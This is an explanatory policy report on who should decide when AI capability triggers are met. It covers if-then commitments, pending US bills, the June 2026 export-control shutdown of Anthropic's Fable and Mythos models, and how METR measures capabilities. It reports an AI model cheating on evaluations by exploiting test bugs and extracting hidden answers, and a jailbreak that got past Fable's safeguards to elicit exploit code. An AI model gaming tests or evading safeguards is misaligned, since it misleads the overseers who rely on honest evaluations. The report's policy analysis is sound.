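# Independent technical bodies as arbiters of AI capability triggers

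## What a capability trigger is and which part of it an arbiter would decide

A capability trigger is a rule that gives a government a specified power over an artificial intelligence (AI) developer or its model once the model can do a specified thing, such as coach a novice through making a biological weapon or break into computer networks without human help. The power might be mild, such as a right to demand documents, or it might be a step-in power, which is a legal power to take over, direct or halt part or all of a private company's work. The arbiter is the person or body that decides whether a model has met the trigger. If the arbiter is a president or a minister, the decision can serve as a pretext, a stated reason for using the power that hides the real, usually political, reason. One suggested safeguard is to give all or part of the decision to a technical body that political leaders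 do not control.

### From company promises to government powers

Companies put capability triggers into practice before governments did, calling them if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X (the "tripwire capability"), the developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay release or even development until it does. In the essay's example, X is the ability to advise a malicious actor so well that he has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires the developer to offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them.

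*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks in which capability thresholds trigger stronger safeguards. Each company sets its own thresholds and interprets the results, and no outsider can check that interpretation with much confidence. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) points out that thresholds differ substantially between developers, that nobody can reliably confirm when one has been crossed, and that commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint. For example, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious rival was outpacing it, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025).

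Legislators have since written the if-then form into law, though mostly as a duty to publish. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish and follow a framework, and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have proposed "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that can lead to limits on development or release if crossed. Under all of these, the developer still decides whether a trigger has been met and what to do in response.

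Governments that have set their own thresholds have usually based them on computing power instead of capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains this choice by noting that a capability often becomes apparent only after training or release. A count of operations also leaves little room for dispute, so it is hard to use as a pretext. But it is only a proxy, and for powers as drastic as a shutdown, American drafters have used language closer to capability and harm, which requires someone to judge whether a model meets it.

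Two bills from July 2026 show how. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, concerns "catastrophic risk", with a line at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model on a written finding that such a risk is imminent. Neither is a capability trigger in the strict sense, since one responds to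 what a model has done and the other to the risk it presents, of which capability is only a part. Both were still proposals in late November, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported, although export-control restrictions had already cut off access to two Anthropic models for more than two weeks in June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

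### The five steps, in an invented case

Suppose a law allows a minister to place an AI developer under supervision once one of its models can carry out a network attack unaided. The supervisor would have to approve every training run and release. The process has five steps: a threshold written in advance, evidence about a particular model, a finding, a determination, and the action with its review. The finding is the technical conclusion that the model does or does not meet the threshold. The determination is the official act that declares the trigger met and so allows the minister to use the power. Everyday speech and some bills do not distinguish between the two.

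A leader with a political motive can abuse such a law in two ways. The first is false declaration, or announcing that the model has crossed the line when it has not, perhaps because Aldgate's owner funds the opposition or because the leader wants the model for himself. The second is suppression, or keeping a true crossing from having its legal effect, perhaps because Aldgate is friendly with the government or the army is waiting for the finished model. Suppression is usually easier because it can consist of doing nothing.

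Discretion enters with the drafting. A law that spoke only of "attacking a network unaided" would leave the minister's lawyers to decide what counts as a network and what counts as aid. Suppose this one is stricter, and requires success in at least half of all attempts to take control of a standard test network, with no human guidance after the first instruction. Someone will still need to revise it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and want mechanisms for replacing the measure itself as well as its value. So a good deal depends on who holds the pen afterwards, and American bills differ widely on this:

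- Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have the secretary of a new AI department adjust its computing threshold every year, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes.
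- The AI Kill Switch Act would have the homeland security secretary redefine the covered companies and technology annually, weighing any factor the secretary considers relevant.
- The FRONTIER Act would allow an under secretary of commerce to raise its coverage thresholds but not to lower them.

The last of these is the safest against false declaration, because no official could stretch the law to reach a small company that had annoyed the president. It protects less against suppression, since an official could raise the threshold to exempt a friend's company. The bill would slow that down by requiring a public rulemaking and a delay of at least 180 days.

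The next part is the evidence. Say that government testers give Aldgate's model twenty attempts and it succeeds in nine. They spend another fortnight improving its tools and instructions, and it succeeds in thirteen. The testers acted honestly both times, but the results fall on opposite sides of the line. The Carnegie Endowment essay explains that a model that seems to lack an ability may show it with different prompting, further training or more tools, while a model that seems to have it may be repeating solutions it has memorised. Testing also leaves room for political interference, because somebody chooses which company to test, when, and for how long. A leader could send the best team to Aldgate and nobody to its rival. The testers would probably come from an AI safety institute, a government office that tests advanced models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center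 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A leader who wanted to suppress findings could cut the institute's budget. Where testing depends on the developer's consent, the leader would not even need to do that, because the developer can refuse. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks only for a framework of voluntary access, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

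The testers must decide whether nine or thirteen is the number that counts, and how much room to leave for error. The tasks in most tests are easier than their real-world equivalents, so the Carnegie Endowment essay allows for a "buffer". The "then" takes effect when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, before it is clearly present. This is sensible when the consequence is tighter security for the model weights, but when the consequence is a government supervisor, it also means that the state may step in before the model can do what the law names. Pressure on the testers at this stage would be hard to see from outside. A telephone call to the chief scientist could change "close to the threshold" to "at the threshold", or keep the report in draft until after an election.

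The minister's determination often involves judgements that no test can supply. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on a 1983 US National Research Council report about hazardous chemicals, which distinguished risk assessment, the attempt to describe a risk accurately, from risk management, which involves value judgements about what to trade for what. The FRONTIER Act's standard is of the second kind, because it treats risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An official applying such a standard could reach either answer about Aldgate without misstating any test results, or could put off answering. The American AI Security Act, which Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced with Representative Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30 more, and MeriTalk reports that the developer could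 release the model if the government did not finish in time. This default protects developers from a stalling agency, but it would also allow a government that preferred not to know the results to let the deadline pass.

The last parts of a trigger are the action and its review. Aldgate's supervisor might stay a month or indefinitely, and might be a retired engineer or a relative of the minister. The AI Kill Switch Act requires orders to be proportionate and gives the company 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, but the petition goes to the same secretary, does not suspend the order, and fails automatically if the secretary does not answer within five days. A federal appeals court can review the order afterwards. The FRONTIER Act would permit a provisional order on a preliminary determination, so the action could come before the finding was complete. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk,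 provisional orders would lapse after about 45 days, and final ones after up to 90 unless renewed. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated would put review before action by requiring the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. All these safeguards work against false declaration, because a company with lawyers can challenge the order, but they don't help against suppression, which produces no order to appeal.

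### Three degrees of delegation

The finding is the natural part to give to a technical body because technical knowledge bears most directly on it. How much this constrains a leader depends on the finding's legal weight.

In its weakest role, the body only advises. The FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels to advise on licensing the private organisations that would assess developers. The Kill Switch Act requires less, since the homeland security secretary need only consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, who serve the same president. Advice is stronger when the recipient has to answer it. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose recommendations the US Department of Energy must respond to but need not accept. Either kind of advice makes both abuses more embarrassing, at least if the public can read it, but doesn't prevent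 them.

In the second arrangement, the minister cannot make a determination without the body's finding. The body then holds a key, meaning one of several separate approvals. An official must collect all of them, or a set number, before using a power. This prevents a false declaration against Aldgate as long as the body stays honest. It does not prevent suppression, because the minister may still decline to act on a positive finding.

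A finding can also compel action. If the body concludes that Aldgate's model meets the threshold, the minister must impose supervision. This prevents suppression, but it doesn't prevent false declaration if the law also lets the minister act without a finding. To prevent both, the law has to make a finding necessary for action and binding on the minister. The body then makes the real decision, and the determination becomes a formality. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something close to this for an AI project run by the US government. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve each major step by a supermajority. Policymakers would still decide questions of strategy, such as whether to negotiate with a rival state after a halt. Anyone who captured such a board would also control every decision that depended on its approval.

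A leader who wants Aldgate under supervision, or wants it left alone, has a reason to distort the finding, and an independent body that gains nothing either way has less reason to do so. An accepted arbiter could also speed up the response to a real emergency. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over whether a model has crossed a threshold can block coordinated action, and they want states to settle well beforehand who will act and with what authority. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) urges governments that restrict advanced AI to publish their criteria and process. Published criteria are more useful if the person applying them cannot be fired for an unwelcome result. An arbiter therefore needs insulation, the legal and practical protections that keep political leaders from dictating a body's decisions. One of these is for-cause protection, a rule that a leader may dismiss an official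 only for listed reasons such as neglect of duty. Such rules secure formal independence, which is independence as written in law, but a body can have a great deal of that and still have very little actual independence, which is independence in practice.

The case for leaving the decision with elected leaders is that taking control of a company is an act of state force, and voters can remove a minister but not a panel of scientists. The technical question is also hard to separate from the political one, as Hastings-Woodhouse concedes, because worry about foreign competitors can shift anyone's tolerance for risk. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that expertise in AI's large-scale dangers is much less settled than expertise in nuclear safety, so the choice of experts may determine the answer. Gottheimer objects to relying on outside testing organisations because, in his view, they lack the capacity and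 the security clearances to replace government reviews. Some critics oppose creating the power at all. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls the bill "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency, and an arbiter would answer only part of his complaint. For those who accept the power but distrust unelected experts, the usual compromise is an override, which lets elected leaders set aside the body's decision, usually openly and under conditions. The minister could then still put Aldgate under supervision against the scientists' advice, but he would have to do so publicly and in his own name.

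## Who makes the decision now in the United States

The president's appointees currently make the decision. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and by 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both offline for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Congress had not defined what a model must be able to do before officials could act this way, and the officials did not need any technical body's agreement.

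### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. It had said repeatedly that models of this class were too good at hacking to release to the general public, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depended heavily on those safeguards.

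Within days, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way round Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the findings during a call with White House officials about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan. The officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was already worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and added that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every laboratory's leading models. At least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House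 ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of what happened next differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had quarrelled with Anthropic for months, gave the government's version publicly on Saturday. In that version, as reported by Albergotti (2026) in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, officials told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the jailbreak, and he said it was not a serious risk and refused to fix it. Nobody disputes that Anthropic thought the finding was minor and told officials so.

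Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also called Amodei on Friday, at President Trump's direction, to tell him that a letter imposing export controls was coming. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. A US official told Axios that Amodei called back that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

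Lutnick had formally required only that Anthropic get a licence before making the models available abroad or to any foreign national. But American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The restriction therefore covered foreign users in the US and some of Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationalities, so in practice the restriction blocked everyone.

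### What the government said, and what Anthropic answered

The government's reasons overlap but differ. In the letter, which Gizmodo quotes in part, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that the models would be used by, or diverted to, military intelligence services. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries Reuters' account of the letter, lists China and Russia among the countries of concern. Sacks cited the jailbreak and Amodei's refusal. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

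The worry about China had some history. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations due to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, who take this account from the Washington Post, add that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

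Anthropic complied with the directive and objected to it the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it reported that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic argued that narrow jailbreaks are probably unavoidable for every developer, so recalling models over them would halt nearly all releases. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

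Anthropic later published its own tests of the central claim. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic is an interested party, but Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic within two days. But some people who took Anthropic's warnings about its models seriously thought, for that reason, that it might have been reckless to release Fable, according to Fortune's column of 16 June 2026.

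The security case is stronger than Anthropic's tests suggest. The model's maker had called the unprotected version too dangerous to sell, and three days after launch officials had a report of a flaw in the protection. They could not know on Friday whether the next flaw would be more serious. Withdrawing a model for a fortnight is expensive but reversible, whereas the damage from an attack on a bank or a power grid may not be. A government could have acted as this one did on those grounds alone.

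It could also have acted out of dislike for Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without exemptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the models and labelling the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it had never applied to an American business. Sacks had called the firm "woke". The June letter restricted only Anthropic, although the company claimed that its rivals' models could do what Amazon had shown.

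None of this proves pretext. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, though he would probably have done so either way. Other facts are stronger evidence against pretext. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, after the company changed its safeguards, and in the meantime it held back OpenAI's next model too. Because the government published no technical finding, outsiders have to guess its motive from such circumstances.

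### A finding about safeguards

The June order does not fit the usual picture of a capability trigger, because the evidence about the safeguards changed in June, whereas Mythos-level ability had existed since April. That was when Anthropic first gave a Mythos model to selected companies, some of which the government had helped to choose. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at or above that level would have to go through the administration. That is a capability threshold of sorts, but the official announced it to a reporter after the event and defined it by reference to a product.

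The remedy was also a safeguard: Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The company did not say that it had made the model weaker. A technical body asked only whether the model could find and exploit software flaws would presumably have answered yes on 12 June and again on 30 June, when the controls ended. To be useful here, an arbiter would have had to judge how well the protections worked and how much a particular bypass added to what attackers could already do.

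Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, as only peripherally involved in the decision to act. Its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before the shutdown, but their evaluations appear to have had little influence on the decision. Citing Politico, Transformer names the people who weighed in: Bessent, Lutnick, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, the under secretary of commerce for industry and security, and three members of the White House staff. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable before its release and had approved it. If that is right, officials reversed an approval in four days on the basis of a private company's report. However, a US official later told Axios that the government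 also ran its own tests once the problem became apparent.

CAISI played a larger part in restoring access. Anthropic's engineers came to Washington that weekend, hoping to show that they had already solved the problem, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. According to the US official, CAISI and the NSA told the company during the negotiations that its changes were not good enough, and Anthropic made more. The heads of various agencies then gradually approved the result. Axios' sources said that Cairncross, the White House science office, the NSA and the Treasury's chief information officer took part in the technical discussions, and one of them said that the matter involved far more agencies than a single technical issue normally would. In practice the decision went through several approvals, but no rule determined whose approval counted. According to Transformer, Bessent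 and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

Lutnick restored access in two stages. On 26 June he wrote to Anthropic that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission covered more than 100 American companies and agencies named in an annex, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not mention Fable, in which Amazon had found the jailbreak, but he noted that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for releases. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, 18 days after imposing them, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Users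 regained access to Fable on 1 July.

Lutnick said publicly that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune reported on 1 July 2026. That is a much looser standard than the one in his first letter, and no test could show whether a model met it. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had examined both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they meant the old ones, their finding is hard to reconcile with the order. Outsiders cannot check because the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that same month, leaving Anthropic as the main public source for what CAISI's researchers had concluded.

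Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and significant computing power. These offers may be sensible, but a company whose main product is offline is badly placed to refuse a request. An official who can both impose a restriction and negotiate the terms for lifting it has leverage that a separate arbiter would remove.

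### GPT-5.6, delayed without an order

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the White House offices of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed it with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June, and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Two days later OpenAI released it to a short list of partners. Quartz (2026) puts the number at 20 and reports that Altman told his staff the government was approving access customer by customer.

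CAISI then did further testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had a green light (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026), and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases.

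That may well be legally correct. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune's report of 26 June 2026. But OpenAI had just watched Lutnick take a competitor's models off the market in an afternoon, and it also said that a staggered launch was not its preferred way to release models. One person familiar with the June letter had predicted this to Axios, calling it "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not "screw with the White House".

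An informal request is in some ways easier to abuse than an order. Lutnick's letter had a date, a legal basis and a signature, and a court could examine it. OpenAI received no determination that it could contest, and the government can deny having made one. Officials could also have let GPT-5.6 be released untested by making no request.

### The legal basis of the June order

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, using a power over emerging technologies that the Commerce Department had never used before, according to an export-control expert whom Reuters consulted. He acted through an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet he applied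 the restriction to foreign nationals of every country. It also notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The larger question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question into Fable. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the model's weights stay on servers in the United States, and only access to what the model can do crosses a border. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls, and it stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. The government's best reply is distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review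 still finds the government's reading a considerable stretch, while Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the authority plausible and the facts unclear. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued over the order.

On 18 June, while the controls were still in force, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asks which technical evaluations lay behind the order, who prepared them, whether the department had held every developer's models to the same standard, and "who in the administration decides whether access can be restored". Most of these questions would already have had answers under an arrangement with a named arbiter and a published threshold. Two of the signatories, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, each introduced a bill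 in July. In a U.S. Senate letter of August 2026, a group of senators also asked for a statutory framework and requested an unclassified account of the administration's current policy within 30 days.

### Who would decide under the pending measures

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security ten days before the action against Anthropic, after infighting over how restrictive and mandatory its testing programme should be. The order calls for a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before general release. According to the White House official who spoke about GPT-5.6, it bars any mandatory federal licence or clearance. The developer therefore decides whether to release a model, and can do so without the government acting first. The order evidently did not stop Lutnick from using export law to the opposite effect.

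Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give the decision to the secretary of homeland security. Lieu introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, according to the US House of Representatives' official record. The draft text from the House would probably not have covered the June case, because a "covered incident" has to happen outside structured testing, and Amazon's researchers were testing. Neither model had caused either the deaths or the $100 million in damage that would meet the bill's threshold.

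Other parts of the definition are much looser. They include a model concealing an "intention" from a monitoring mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", which can mean behaving contrary to instructions in any "high-stakes context". Today's AI agents disobey instructions fairly often, so a secretary who wanted grounds for an order could probably find an example at most large developers. The bill requires no outside finding. It provides for a report to Congress after an order, but it exempts from freedom-of-information laws the non-public information that companies submit, and it sets no expiry date for orders. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The draft also does not limit the use of export controls, so the government would keep that way of forcing a shutdown and gain a second.

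The American AI Security Act would make a planned release, instead of an incident, the trigger for evaluation by the NSA. The agency has the clearances and technical staff for the work, but it is part of the Defense Department, which was in litigation with Anthropic. It had also reportedly argued for controls on Anthropic before anyone reported the jailbreak. A company in Anthropic's position would have reason to doubt the agency's neutrality, even if its technical work were impeccable.

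The White House's autumn measures depend on the companies' consent. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). A president can create such an office alone, but only a statute can give it new powers over companies. Clayton could still have considerable influence by deciding when to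 use existing powers, and the president can dismiss him at any time.

| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | Commerce's judgement that foreign access carries an unacceptable risk | Commerce secretary, in June at the president's direction | None for lifting the June controls | A model stays available; once restricted, it stays restricted |
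| Executive order of 2 June | A developer volunteers a model | The developer | Up to 30 days of early access | The developer releases the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | A "covered incident" | Homeland security secretary | Five days to answer a company's petition | No order; if one exists, silence on a petition leaves it in force |
| American AI Security Act | A planned release | NSA carries out the evaluation | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | The developer may release the model |
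| White House accord | None with legal force | The companies, with outside auditors | None with legal force | No legal consequence |
| Super Intelligence Force | None in statute | Its head answers to the president | None in statute | Existing law applies |

No measure in the table requires a finding from a body outside the president's control. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act comes closer with its licensed private assessors, but they would not have the power to suspend a model.

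Lieu's and Obernolte's bills were still pending after the elections of 3 November 2026. If the present Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, they lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Until Congress passes a law, a commerce secretary who wants to take a model off the market can cite the June letter as a precedent.

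## What a technical body can establish about a model, and how surely

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick in June asked which technical evaluations his order was based on. A statutory arbiter would need to be able to answer that question. Its answer would depend on what the developer let it see, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities, what it knew about the safeguards, and how sure the law required it to be. It could usually offer only a probability, and technical knowledge alone cannot settle how high that probability should be before the government sends in a supervisor.

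### What the testers need

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. With "black-box" access to the model, testers can only send it questions and read the answers. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of its inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. "White-box" access opens the whole system, so testers can also train the model further to see what it could learn to do. With more access, testers are less likely to miss a dangerous ability (a false negative) or overestimate one (a false positive). The paper suggests that white-box access may suit cases where the decision to deploy a model depends on the test results, as it nearly always would for an arbiter. Outside testers often get only days with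 a model. AISI and the testing organisation Apollo, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Drawing out a model's abilities takes time. Testers have to design tasks for the particular model, fix the ones that break, and run them again. They also need to tell whether the model can't do a task or is refusing to, which is easier if they can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

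The arbiter would have to test the model without its safeguards, to see what a thief could do with stolen weights, and with them, to see what a customer could get out of it. The June dispute over Fable concerned the model with its safeguards in place. Testing safeguards properly means learning how they work and how to get round them, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage this risk with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and reading rooms on the developer's premises.

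A body that sees only released models may also get the wrong answer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times the earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was 1.9 because it included unreleased models. Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but it would be a poor reason to keep them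 from a judge reviewing a takeover.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, notes that developers currently grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. It calls for multi-year agreements that tie industry funding to access, including access to internal systems, so that a company can't quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

### Three scores for one model

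METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. Testers give a model more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and find the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon does not measure how long the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

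In June 2026 METR tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task disallowed. METR (2026) published the result under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
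| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; far outside the reliable range |

Suppose a law set its threshold at 40 hours, a full working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall well below it under the standard rule and far above it if cheating counted as success. If METR discarded the cheating attempts, the best estimate would be above the threshold, but the uncertainty interval would begin below it. An official who could choose the scoring rule after seeing the results could get either answer without altering any data.

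Whether cheating should count as a failure depends on what the law is about. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. This doesn't show that it could have done the programming, so it should count as a failure under a law about long programming jobs. But under a law about breaking into computer systems, it would be some evidence of the relevant ability. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so even a small change to the instructions might change the estimate.

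METR considered none of the three figures robust, but concluded that the model did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. This is reasonable for a model that is probably far from the threshold, but it would be weak support for a finding about a model close to it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR also says that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

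Uncertainty came from the task set as well as from cheating. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) attributes the wide interval to the model solving some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little to mark its upper limit. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one task required models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

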